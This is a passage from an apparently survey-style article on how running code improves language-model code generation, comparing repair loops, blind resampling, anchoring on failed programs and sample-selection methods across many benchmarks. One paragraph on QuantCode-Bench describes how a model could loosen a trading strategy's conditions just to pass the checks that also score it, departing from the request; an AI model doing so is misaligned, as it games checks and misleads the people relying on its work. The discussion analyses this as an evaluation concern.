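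Prompts in real benchmarks sometimes omit details that the tests require. In the self-debugging experiments, more than 10% of GPT-4's faulty MBPP programs needed only a different order or type of arguments, even though the prompt already included one of the tests. Arimbur's first-attempt prompts contained only the function's signature and description, and the repair loop then used the same tests that scored the programs. Every model gained more on MBPP than on HumanEval. Arimbur attributes this to MBPP's lower first-attempt scores and shorter problems, but missing details in its brief descriptions probably contributed too.

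Format can have the same effect. In a small trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 0% at the first attempt and 16% after repair. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the zero, since Llama 3.1 8B solved 10% of the same problems at the first attempt. The problems require programs to read input and print output in a specific format, and Flash may well have got this format right only after seeing the errors.

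The choice of problems can also inflate a gain. In Zhang and Kothari's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 68.8% on 32 LeetCode problems, chosen because the models had failed them most often in an earlier test. A model that fails a problem once can solve it on another try, so some of the increase would have appeared without any feedback. After each wrong answer, the feedback also included the failing test and its expected output. Still, the choice of problems does not explain as easily why the two reasoning models kept improving over many rounds while the other two levelled off after one or two.

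*ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this kind of leakage. It gave models five attempts at each of 118 problems from university programming contests. Models got full feedback on the examples in the problem statement, but the hidden tests returned only the type of error, such as "wrong answer", as contest judges do. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model, solved 34 problems (28.8%) in an average of 1.21 attempts each. That is about seven extra attempts in total, so repair produced at most seven of the solutions and raised the score by no more than six points. DeepSeek-R1 solved 17 problems (14.4%) in an average of 2.06 attempts each, or about 18 extra attempts in total. Each problem allowed at most four extra attempts, so at least five of the solutions needed repair, which added at least four points to the score.

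### Harder tasks and current models

Current models have little room to improve on HumanEval, but the gains on harder tasks are still large. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 requests for trading strategies to be written with Backtrader, a Python library. A program has to compile, run on past market data and make at least one trade. Another language model then checks that it matches the request. After each failure, the model writing the program receives the error type and message. The table shows the percentage of requests solved by the first, third, fifth and tenth attempt.

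| Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8 | 95.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.2 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5 | 30.9 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.2 |

The strongest models again made nearly 90% of their gain in the first two repair rounds. Qwen3-8B made less than half of its gain by then, so a limit of two repairs suits strong models better than weak ones.

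Running the code helps here partly because the failures depend on facts that aren't in the request. In 17.8% of first attempts, the strategy ran without error but never traded because its conditions never occurred in the data. However, the same checks provide the feedback and determine the score. If the feedback shows that a strategy never trades, the model can loosen the conditions until it does, and only the check by the other model would catch a change that departs from the request. That check rejected 2.7% of first attempts and 5.6% of final programs. The loop repaired many technical errors, but some of the repaired programs implemented the wrong strategy.

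On some specialised tasks, the best models now have little left to gain from running their code. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write control software for a simulated microcontroller, with 15 runs per model under each of four conditions. GPT-5.4 passed 13 runs with one attempt and 14 when it could build, run and test its own code. It passed 15 when the hidden tests also returned a pass or fail, and 14 when they returned full details. Differences of one or two runs could easily be chance. Weaker models gained far more from feedback.

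Coding agents gain more than simple repair loops on some tasks, but they also differ from a single attempt in more ways. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), an exam in using office software, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8%, which was 32.6 points above the same model with a single attempt. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 gained 16.4 points. The agents could run and repair their code, but they also had an hour per task and a free choice of tools, while the single attempts could use only the libraries listed in the prompt. In *CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent raised accuracy on difficult contest problems from 25.8% to 48.5%, as judged by hidden tests. Besides running code, it used extra generated tests and notes from earlier problems.

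*3DCodeEdit* (2026) has better controls. In its tasks, a model edits a program that builds a three-dimensional object, and failures usually occur because the model doesn't foresee what its code will build. Full feedback on the result raised GPT-6.1-sol's score from 64.7% to 85.6%. More reasoning before a single attempt raised it to only 74.7%, so the feedback provided something that extra reasoning did not.

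Another control gave models extra rounds in which they only reread their code. Every model that could process images did better when it saw pictures of the object it had built than when it only reread its code, by up to 7.1 points. This comparison separates the value of the pictures, which only running the program can provide, from the value of the extra rounds.

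## Experiments that give both sides the same number of attempts

Researchers can separate the value of the error messages from that of the extra attempts by giving the repair loop and its baseline the same number of attempts. They then credit the loop only with what it solves beyond the baseline. The usual baseline is blind resampling, which repeats the original prompt after each failure.

Blind resampling still runs the code, so both sides learn whether each attempt passed. The difference in their accuracy shows how much the model gains from also seeing its failed program and the diagnosis. An assistant that can't run code can't use either method, so a tie doesn't mean that running code is useless.

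### Drafts and repairs on one budget

Olausson and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They arranged the attempts as a repair tree, with the problem at the root, the model's first drafts branching from it, and one or more repairs branching from each failed draft. Every program in the tree counts towards the budget. A tree with ten drafts and one repair of each failed draft contains up to 20 programs, so the baseline is pass@20 without repair.

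On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4's pass rate with ten drafts and one repair each was 1.05 times the rate for 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs each, it was 0.97 times the rate for 22 fresh drafts. If fresh drafts solved 60% of the problems in both cases, drafts with repairs would solve about 63% and 58%. The best mixture of drafts and repairs raised GPT-4's pass rate 8% above the rate for fresh drafts alone, in relative terms. GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS as a whole, though its relative gain on the competition problems reached 34%.

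More drafts consistently made repair more competitive, while more repairs of the same drafts often made it less competitive. Olausson and colleagues' explanation is that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. Many repair loops start from a single draft and keep revising it, which looks like a poor way to use a limited number of attempts.

Repair also depended on how well the bug was explained. In these experiments, a model used the error message to write a short explanation of the bug, then repaired the program. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5, repair beat fresh drafts at every budget, and explanations from human programmers improved GPT-4's own repairs. So the test output contained useful information that the weaker model could not extract by itself. Measuring the budget in programs slightly favours repair, because it ignores the text of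 the explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same trends when they counted tokens.

### Four ways to ask again

A repair prompt adds both the failed program and information about the failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated their effects using the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model attempted each of the 378 problems in MBPP+ once. If that attempt failed, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions.

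One condition was blind resampling. A placebo notice gave the model the original prompt, the failed program and a statement that the program was wrong, but no test output. A feedback prompt added the failed program, the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned. A reflection prompt gave the same feedback and asked the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

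| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Placebo notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Feedback | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Feedback and reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Compared with no retry, feedback raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points and blind resampling raised it by 18.3, so the repair loop did 6.1 points worse than asking again. In most of the literature, the 12.2-point gain would look like a clear success. McAndrews's gains with models of similar size don't contradict the resampling result, because they were measured against a single draft.

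The whole 18.3-point gain required running the code, but the small models did not need to see the test output. Feedback beat the placebo notice by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference at 3B amounts to about ten problems, and an experiment of this size can easily miss a modest benefit from the output. Still, the set-up should have favoured feedback, because the failing inputs came from the same tests that determined the score.

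Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens. At 1.5B it produced 63,000, compared with 129,000 for feedback and 345,000 for reflection. Reflection scored highest at 7B, but its 0.8-point lead was not significant and it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

If test output might contain confidential data, a sandbox could run the code and return only pass or fail. On short, self-contained functions, a small model would probably lose little or no accuracy this way. It would lose much more if the code were not run at all.

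### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying another approach. Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts and found that 2% to 14% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program under blind resampling, compared with 33% to 68% when the prompt contained the failed program. A loop that shows the model its failed program may therefore repeat the same wrong answer in half of its eight retries.

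Reflection weakened the effect somewhat, reducing nearly identical retries by about a third. At every size, it scored at least as well as the other two prompts that showed the failed program. Writing out the diagnosis may make it easier to abandon an approach.

Small models might do worse with longer prompts. To check, Verma added two solved problems to the prompt, either chosen at random or similar to the current one, and found no significant change in accuracy. That counts against prompt length as the cause, but the anchoring result concerns retries on problems the model had already failed, while this check apparently measured first attempts on all problems. Its scores without examples equal the first-attempt scores in the table.

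Verma also repeated the main experiment with an uncompressed version of the 1.5B model and with two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, another family of open models. The loss appeared each time but was smaller for models with better first attempts. The table's third column shows the gap between the placebo notice and blind resampling. The last column shows that gap divided by the share of problems the model failed at first.

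| Model | First attempt (%) | Loss (points) | Loss per failed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7% |

Across the six rows, Verma reports a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt accuracy and the size of the loss. The proposed explanation is that a better model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one, so sticking to it does less harm. This is plausible, but part of the correlation arises because a model that fails fewer problems has fewer retries in which a bad prompt can do damage. The loss per failure is roughly level for the four weaker configurations and falls only for the two strongest. The trend is still there, but fewer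 points support it than the correlation suggests.

If this trend continues, anchoring should barely reduce a much stronger model's accuracy. That alone would make repair as good as blind resampling. Repair would be better only if the model also used information from the test output.

### Problems that eight samples failed to solve

Blind resampling can easily fix a failure that was bad luck, so a problem that the model has already failed many times is a harder test. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave three models with 0.5B to 1.5B parameters problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and kept 290 model-problem pairs for which none of eight saved samples had passed the public tests. Each pair then got four new attempts under each of five conditions. A pair counted as solved under a condition if at least one of the four programs passed both the public tests and a set of tests that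 never appeared in any prompt.

| Contents of the retry prompt | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Original problem only (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic reminders | 11 |
| Test facts without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and test facts | 26 |

The test facts were up to six public tests that the program had failed, with their inputs and expected outputs. The generic reminders were the placebo. They had the same number of bullet points and came with the same program and instruction, but they contained nothing about the problem.

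As in Verma's experiment, showing a model only its failed program was worse than blind resampling, which solved 18 more cases. The sentence telling the model that it had failed was probably not the cause, because the model still solved 23 cases when that sentence was added to the original prompt without the program. İşcan does not attribute the whole difference to the code itself, because the prompts with code were also about three times as long.

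Test facts, however, did help. When shown with the same failed program, they led to 15 more solved cases than the generic reminders. The model solved 22 cases only with the facts and 7 only with the reminders, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. The facts offset the harm from the failed program and brought the total back to that of blind resampling.

The tie at 26 leaves a good deal of uncertainty, with İşcan's 95% interval for the difference running from 4.4 percentage points in favour of resampling to 4.4 in favour of repair. Repair and resampling both solved 6 of the same cases, and each solved 20 that the other did not. Successes were rare on these very hard cases, and two separate runs of blind resampling might overlap just as little, so the small overlap isn't enough to show that repair and resampling suit different problems or that a loop should use both.

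### Does the content of the feedback matter?

Verma found no measurable benefit from test output over a placebo, while İşcan did find a benefit. Their estimates differ less than their conclusions suggest. As a share of the problems the models had failed, the benefit was about 0%, 6% and 3% for Verma's three models, and 5% across İşcan's 290 cases. İşcan's estimate is within Verma's range, and it was easier to distinguish from zero because it was based on more failures.

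The two experiments also share one combination of model and benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on MBPP+. In İşcan's experiment, the model solved 6 of 47 cases with test facts and 2 with generic reminders, while in Verma's, the feedback and placebo scores were identical. İşcan's difference of four cases is too small to be conclusive.

Differences in design might explain some of the rest. İşcan's prompts listed up to six failed tests and showed the program that had passed the most public tests so far, while Verma's showed the model's previous attempt. A diagnosis is probably more useful when the program is nearly correct. Fresh attempts also rarely worked in İşcan's cases, which left more room for new information to help.

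Another possible explanation is that the benefit in İşcan's main sample was partly luck. On 60 other cases, test facts did slightly worse than the generic reminders, with one case solved only with the facts and three only with the reminders. İşcan also looked for when repair worked best. When the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, giving the model the failed program with test facts solved ten more cases than blind resampling. When the best earlier program had passed none, this method solved eight fewer. This would be expected if the model anchors on the program it is shown, since that program is worth keeping only if it is nearly correct.

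However, İşcan found this pattern only after seeing the results, and it weakened in a new run on 69 of the cases where the diagnosis should have been most useful. Repair with test facts solved six more of them than blind resampling, which could be chance, and only one more than the placebo, which gave generic reminders instead.

A later paper, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), supports the same conclusion. A learned controller chose which error information to put in the prompt for 40 hard cases. The model solved 10 with the real information and 12 with a placebo of the same layout. İşcan also trained the model on examples of its errors, and it then solved 8 cases, the same number as without the training. These results show that the error information achieved little for models of this size, but the counts are small and come from public tests only, so they can't show that the placebo was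 better or even equally good.

Neither author found a repair prompt that clearly beat blind resampling. They disagree about whether the test output offsets some of the harm from showing the model the failed program.

### Larger models

Arimbur's comparison on HumanEval is more favourable to repair. Four of the models from the main experiment also produced five independent samples per problem, with these results:

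| Model | Repair (%) | Five samples (%) | Tokens, repair | Tokens, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |

The smallest model did better with fresh samples, and the three stronger ones did at least as well with repair. Arimbur concludes that error messages become more valuable than variety as models improve, which would extend the trend in Verma's data. But the differences are small, between four and six problems out of 164.

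Temperature is another possible cause of these results. Arimbur ran the repair loop at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and drew the independent samples at 0.8, where it picks more randomly. Resampling needs some randomness, because at temperature 0 the model would return much the same program every time, but randomness can also make individual programs worse. Verma avoided the problem by using 0.8 for every kind of retry. Arimbur acknowledges that a clean comparison would also need a repair loop at the higher temperature.

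The token savings of 11% to 54% are doubtful for a different reason. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, but the totals for resampling seem to include all five samples for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, resampling used 231,000 tokens for 820 samples, or about 280 tokens each. The repair loop needed 236 attempts. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass and needed a similar number, it would have used about 70,000 tokens, fewer than the 112,000 for repair. Repair prompts are longer because they contain the failed program and the error. In Verma's experiment, where every condition stopped at the first pass, blind resampling used the fewest tokens.

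Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, used harder problems, from the programming contest dataset CodeContests, and kept the temperature the same on both sides. Each model wrote three programs per problem and could submit one. It either wrote the three independently, with the public tests used to choose the submission, or wrote one and repaired it twice. They scored the submissions on additional tests.

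GPT-4o solved 27.6% of the problems with independent programs and 23.1% with repairs. Llama 3.1 did better with repairs: the 405B model solved 35.4%, compared with 32.9% with independent programs, and the 70B model solved 29.5%, compared with 27.3%. These runs used a temperature of 0.2, at which independent programs tend to resemble one another, and this may have lowered their scores. At a temperature of 1.0, the 70B model solved 24.1% with either method, so the advantage of repair for that model depended on the temperature.

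Repair did better when the prompts also asked for explicit reasoning. GPT-4o then solved 31.5% with repairs, compared with 29.0% for independent programs that also used reasoning prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 40.1% and 31.8%. These are among the strongest results for repair at an equal number of programs, but they come from the best of many prompts, and the budget didn't count the reasoning text.

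Longer chains of repairs were a poor use of a large number of attempts. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 programs per problem and submitted ten, it did best with chains of at most three programs. More detailed feedback didn't reliably help either. Zheng and colleagues tested feedback ranging from a bare pass or fail to a debugger's record of intermediate values, and found that detailed feedback could make the programs more alike. That matters little with three programs, but with hundreds it wastes many of the attempts.

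### Reasoning models

A reasoning model might escape anchoring, since it can spend thousands of tokens reconsidering an approach before it writes any code. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 167 LiveCodeBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In parallel sampling, the model wrote several programs independently, and the answer was the one that passed the most tests, including both the public tests and others that Gemini generated. In sequential sampling, the model saw its earlier work before each new attempt, and in some versions it also saw the errors from the public tests.

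Parallel sampling was consistently better than sequential chains, and Gu and colleagues tested two possible explanations. The first was that parallel sampling can choose among several programs, while a sequential chain submits its last one. Letting the chains choose in the same way narrowed the gap, because some had written a correct program and then broken it, but parallel sampling remained better. The second was prompt length, which did not explain the gap. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's individual programs between about 61% and 63%.

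That left a lack of exploration. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when written independently and 0.96 when written in sequence. The models also reasoned for much less time when the prompt contained an earlier answer. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same public test, and its fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical. So models much stronger than Verma's also repeat themselves, even when shown an error message.

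In another condition, Gu and colleagues also gave the sequential chains the errors from the hidden tests, and used those tests to choose among the parallel programs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14B model, sequential sampling then matched parallel sampling but did not beat it, and for the 7B model it still trailed. Weak public tests therefore caused part of sequential sampling's earlier deficit, because a chain that passed them received no further errors even if its program was wrong. Real users don't have hidden tests, so they can't provide feedback this complete.

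*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls repeated answers "attractors" and argues that they are a common failure of sequential methods in general. It also cites several earlier studies in which sequential attempts with ordinary models had no advantage over parallel ones.

Newer models don't obviously change this. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost reasoning models on 100 contest problems. Writing a second program and keeping whichever passed more of the public examples corrected 31 of the 500 results and broke none. The two models with enough context for it also tried one round of self-criticism and revision. This left Qwen3-Next at 76%, whereas a second program had raised it to 82%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 99% to 98%, though it had almost no room to improve.

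A single attempt could already run its program on the public examples before submitting it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of error messages. Any easy repairs may have been made within the first attempt. Revision also cost less than a second program, at 2.5 cents per problem against 3.8 for Qwen3-Next, although its permitted budget was larger. One extra round of revision added nothing for these two models, but the comparison does not show what it would have added at equal cost.

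### When an agent should start again

A coding agent can do more with feedback than a simple repair loop. It may run dozens of experiments, keep notes and decide to abandon an approach. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) asked how long continuing this way beats starting afresh. They tested Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Kimi Code and Gemini CLI on 14 open-ended tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors. Each submission received a numerical score instead of a pass or fail, and a session could use up to 100 million tokens.

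To compare tasks with different scoring scales, Liu and colleagues converted the scores to Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost. If one side draws ten times as many independent samples as the other, the best sample overall is ten times as likely to come from that side. Independent sampling therefore gains 400 points each time the budget grows tenfold, whatever the task, which provides an exact benchmark.

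Several agents at first improved faster than the benchmark rate, so using feedback helped them more than fresh attempts would have. Their progress then slowed, and at the largest budgets, every agent was improving more slowly than the benchmark rate across all tasks combined. At that point, a new session would have been a better use of the next tokens.

On a shape-packing task, Liu and colleagues used the crossover point to split 100 million tokens into three separate sessions. This scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short ones. Splitting the budget at the crossover point also beat both extremes on a set of machine-learning tasks. All the sessions used feedback throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have done without it. It does suggest that current agents benefit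 from feedback for far longer than the small models in Verma's and İşcan's experiments, but that the agents, too, eventually do better by starting over.

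## Choosing among samples by running them, with given or self-written tests

In the equal-budget experiments, independent programs often did at least as well as repairs, but only because a test identified the ones that worked. Choosing is harder when a model has written thousands of programs and may submit only a few, or when nobody has supplied tests. Execution-guided sampling runs the programs and uses the results to choose among them or to guide what the model writes next.

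### Filtering and grouping

Suppose a model writes 1,000 versions of the median function, and the only public test checks that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2. The system runs every version on this test and discards those that fail. Functions that return the upper of the two middle values on even-length lists pass along with the correct ones.

The system then runs the survivors on new inputs, such as 4, 1, 3, 2, whose correct outputs are unknown. Some functions return 2.5, some 3 and some 2, so they fall into three groups. Functions that agree on every new input probably do the same thing, so submitting two of them would waste a submission. The system submits one function from the largest group, then one from the next largest, and so on. Starting with the largest group makes sense if correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

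*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how DeepMind's AlphaCode system used this procedure on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and could submit ten. The example tests in the problem statements eliminated about 99% of the programs, but thousands could remain. A second model, trained to write test inputs, produced the new inputs used to group the remaining programs.

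Filtering can bring a large gain on its own. The same paper lists results for Codex on the introductory problems in APPS. One program chosen at random solved 4.1% of them. When Codex generated 1,000 programs per problem and one was chosen from those that passed the example tests, the rate rose to 22.8%. Submitting all 1,000 solved 25.0%, so the filter captured about nine-tenths of the possible gain. Some of the programs counted as correct were probably wrong. When the AlphaCode team checked one accepted program by hand for each of 50 APPS problems, 60% were incorrect.

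Grouping added less. With 100,000 programs per problem, it raised the share of validation problems that AlphaCode's largest model solved from 28.2% to 31.8%. Filtering alone needed a million programs to reach the same score. On a separate test set, grouping added between 0.8 and 2.2 points. In ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked, on average, close to the median human contestant.

### Olympiad problems

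The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The official grader scores every submission, and the best result on each subtask counts.

OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training on programming. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped them by their outputs on 256 inputs. The model wrote the code that generated these inputs and the code that checked whether they met the problem's constraints. The system ranked the groups using the public tests, errors on the generated inputs and a learned estimate of each program's quality.

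*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, on the 2025 IOI problems. Its system, GenCluster, drew 5,000 programs per subtask, grouped them by their outputs on 100 inputs, and ranked the groups in a tournament. In each match, the model read one program from each of two groups and picked the better one.

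The table gives the scores, out of 600, for several ways of choosing among the same programs.

| Contest and model | Submissions per problem | Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| 2024, o1-ioi | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
| 2024, o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362 |
| 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 50 | At random | 300 |
| 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 50 | Longest reasoning | 277 |
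| 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 50 | Largest groups first | 300 |
| 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 50 | Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| 2025, gpt-oss-120b | 50 | Grouping and tournament | 447 |

OpenAI's selection method gained 57 points over a random choice, just over a quarter of the gain that unlimited submissions would have brought. The result put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile, while 362 points would have been just enough for a gold medal. GenCluster gained 147 points and earned gold, ten points ahead of the best silver medallist.

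Submitting from the largest groups first, which had worked best for AlphaCode, was no better than chance for gpt-oss-120b. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, since the most common answer is unlikely to be right when correct programs are rare. Another reason may be that AlphaCode formed its groups after the example tests had removed 99% of the programs, whereas GenCluster discarded only programs that failed to compile or produced an empty output.

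So most of GenCluster's gain came from a model reading and comparing code. Running the programs made this practical by reducing thousands of them to fewer groups, but the method still used about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and about as many again for the tournament.

On Codeforces problems, most of o1-ioi's gain from choosing among samples came from a simple filter that rejected programs that failed the public tests. The filter raised its contest rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214. o1-ioi could also run code while working on a problem, so even the 1807 rating does not measure single-shot generation.

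Both olympiad systems also benefited from the official grader, which gave them up to 50 reliable verdicts per problem. They stopped working on a subtask once a submission earned full marks.

### Stronger models with simpler selection

OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 on the 2024 problems with 50 submissions each. OpenAI drew 1,024 programs per problem and, without grouping them, submitted the 50 that took the model the most computation to write. A similar rule, choosing the program with the longest reasoning, did worse than random choice for gpt-oss-120b. Without a random-choice score for o3, there is little reason to credit the rule for the result, and o3 probably just wrote better programs.

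But o3 still relied on execution. It ran its programs on the public tests and revised them. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple second program, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. o3 learned to do this during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's researchers had designed o1-ioi's selection steps by hand. Without running code, o3 would lose these checks, so its score doesn't show how well an assistant that can only suggest code would do.

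For the 2025 contest, OpenAI used an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models with no special training for the IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. Under the same limit of 50 submissions, the ensemble scored 533, which would have placed it sixth among the human contestants. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI had not disclosed its method or how much computation it used.

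Selecting among samples can now improve accuracy only slightly on easier contest problems. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved nearly all such problems on its first attempt.

### Running a program before it is finished

EG-CFG, the method in *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (2025), runs code while the model is still writing. After each completed line, the model drafts several possible continuations. The system runs these drafts on the supplied tests, records what happens at each step, and puts the record into a second prompt. The model then chooses each token of the next line by combining its probabilities under the two prompts:

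$$P(\text{token}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{plain}}(\text{token})^{\,1-\gamma}\; P_{\text{run}}(\text{token})^{\,\gamma}$$

Here *P*<sub>plain</sub> comes from the ordinary prompt, *P*<sub>run</sub> comes from the prompt with the record, and γ sets how strongly the record counts. At γ = 0 the record has no effect, and at γ = 1 only the prompt with the record matters. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two.

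Suppose the model has just written the line of the median function that sorts the numbers. Under the ordinary prompt, it gives probability 0.6 to returning the middle element and 0.4 to first checking whether the list has even length. Adding the record of a draft that returned 3 where the test expects 2.5 changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. With γ at 2, the combined probabilities are about 0.11 and 0.89, so the model will probably avoid the bug without finishing the faulty version.

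EG-CFG repeats the whole process with different numbers of drafts, draft lengths, temperatures and prompts. Because this gives it many attempts at each problem, a fair baseline would be plain sampling with the same number of attempts and the same tests.

### Sampling combined with repair

S\*, the method in *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (2025), generates several programs in parallel and debugs each one over several rounds. To choose among the results, it creates inputs on which the programs disagree. For example, a correct median function and one that returns the upper middle value agree on every odd-length list, but on the list 4, 1, 3, 2 they return 2.5 and 3. Deciding which output is right for that list is a much narrower question than whether either function is correct in general.

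With S\*, GPT-4o mini scored 3.7% higher on LiveCodeBench than o1-preview, a reasoning model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, also using S\*, reached 86.7%, compared with 88.5% for o1 at its high setting. Sampling and testing can therefore make up for a weaker model. These comparisons don't measure the gain from S\* itself, because they don't include scores for the same models without it.

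### Agreement between programs and self-written tests

If a request comes without tests, the model can write its own. CodeT, a method from 2022, allows for some of these tests being wrong. The model writes many programs and many tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It takes the final answer from the highest-scoring group.

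For example, suppose a model writes ten median functions and seven tests. Three tests use odd-length lists. Another three use even-length lists and correctly expect the mean of the middle two values. The seventh also uses an even-length list but wrongly expects the upper of the two. Four functions are correct and pass six tests, so they score 4 × 6 = 24. Five return the upper value on even-length lists and pass four tests, so they score 5 × 4 = 20. The last function crashes every time and scores zero. CodeT picks a correct function, even though more functions share the bug.

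If two of the correct even-length tests had also expected the upper value, the correct functions would have scored 16 and the faulty ones 30. So the method fails when the programs and tests contain the same misunderstanding, which is a real risk when one model writes both.

*ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two later selection methods on 182 LiveCodeBench problems. B4 uses statistics to choose among programs when the self-written tests are unreliable. ALGO takes its expected answers from a simple brute-force program that the model also writes. GPT-5.2 solved 62.7% of the problems with one program, 64.5% with B4 and 66.8% with ALGO. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were 44.5%, 45.6% and 44.8%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 16.3% to 10.1% with B4 and 8.1% with ALGO. A weak model's tests may well favour programs that share its mistakes.

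A system can also choose among programs without expected answers. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffCodeGen, which creates inputs by fuzzing, or varying inputs automatically to reach more parts of the code. It then compares the programs' behaviour to choose among them, with no further calls to the model. He and colleagues report that it is as accurate as other recent methods or more so, and uses a fraction of their time and tokens.

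### How a wrong test spoils a correct program

Wrong tests can do more harm in a repair loop than in selection, because the model may change a correct program to satisfy them. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, show GPT-4o doing this on a HumanEval problem. The function should return the largest index at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. GPT-4o's first program was correct. With the names changed, it was:

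```python
def last_drop(values):
    for i in range(len(values) - 1, 0, -1):
        if values[i] < values[i - 1]:
            return i
    return -1
```

The loop searches backwards, so the first drop it finds is the last one in the list. GPT-4o also wrote a test that expected 1 for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Python counts positions from 0, and the final number is smaller than the one before it, so the right answer is 4. The program returned 4 and failed the test. GPT-4o then accepted the test's answer and reversed the direction of the search:

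```python
    for i in range(1, len(values)):
```

The revised program returns the first drop instead of the last. It passes the faulty test, and it also passes both examples in the original request, because neither list has more than one drop. But for the list 2, 1, 4, 3, it returns 1 instead of 3.

### Repair with self-written tests

Chen and colleagues had four models write ten tests per problem and repair any program that failed at least one. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's expected answers were right, but all ten were right for only 59.1% of the problems. When it wrote 20 tests per problem, all 20 were right for 48.2% of the problems.

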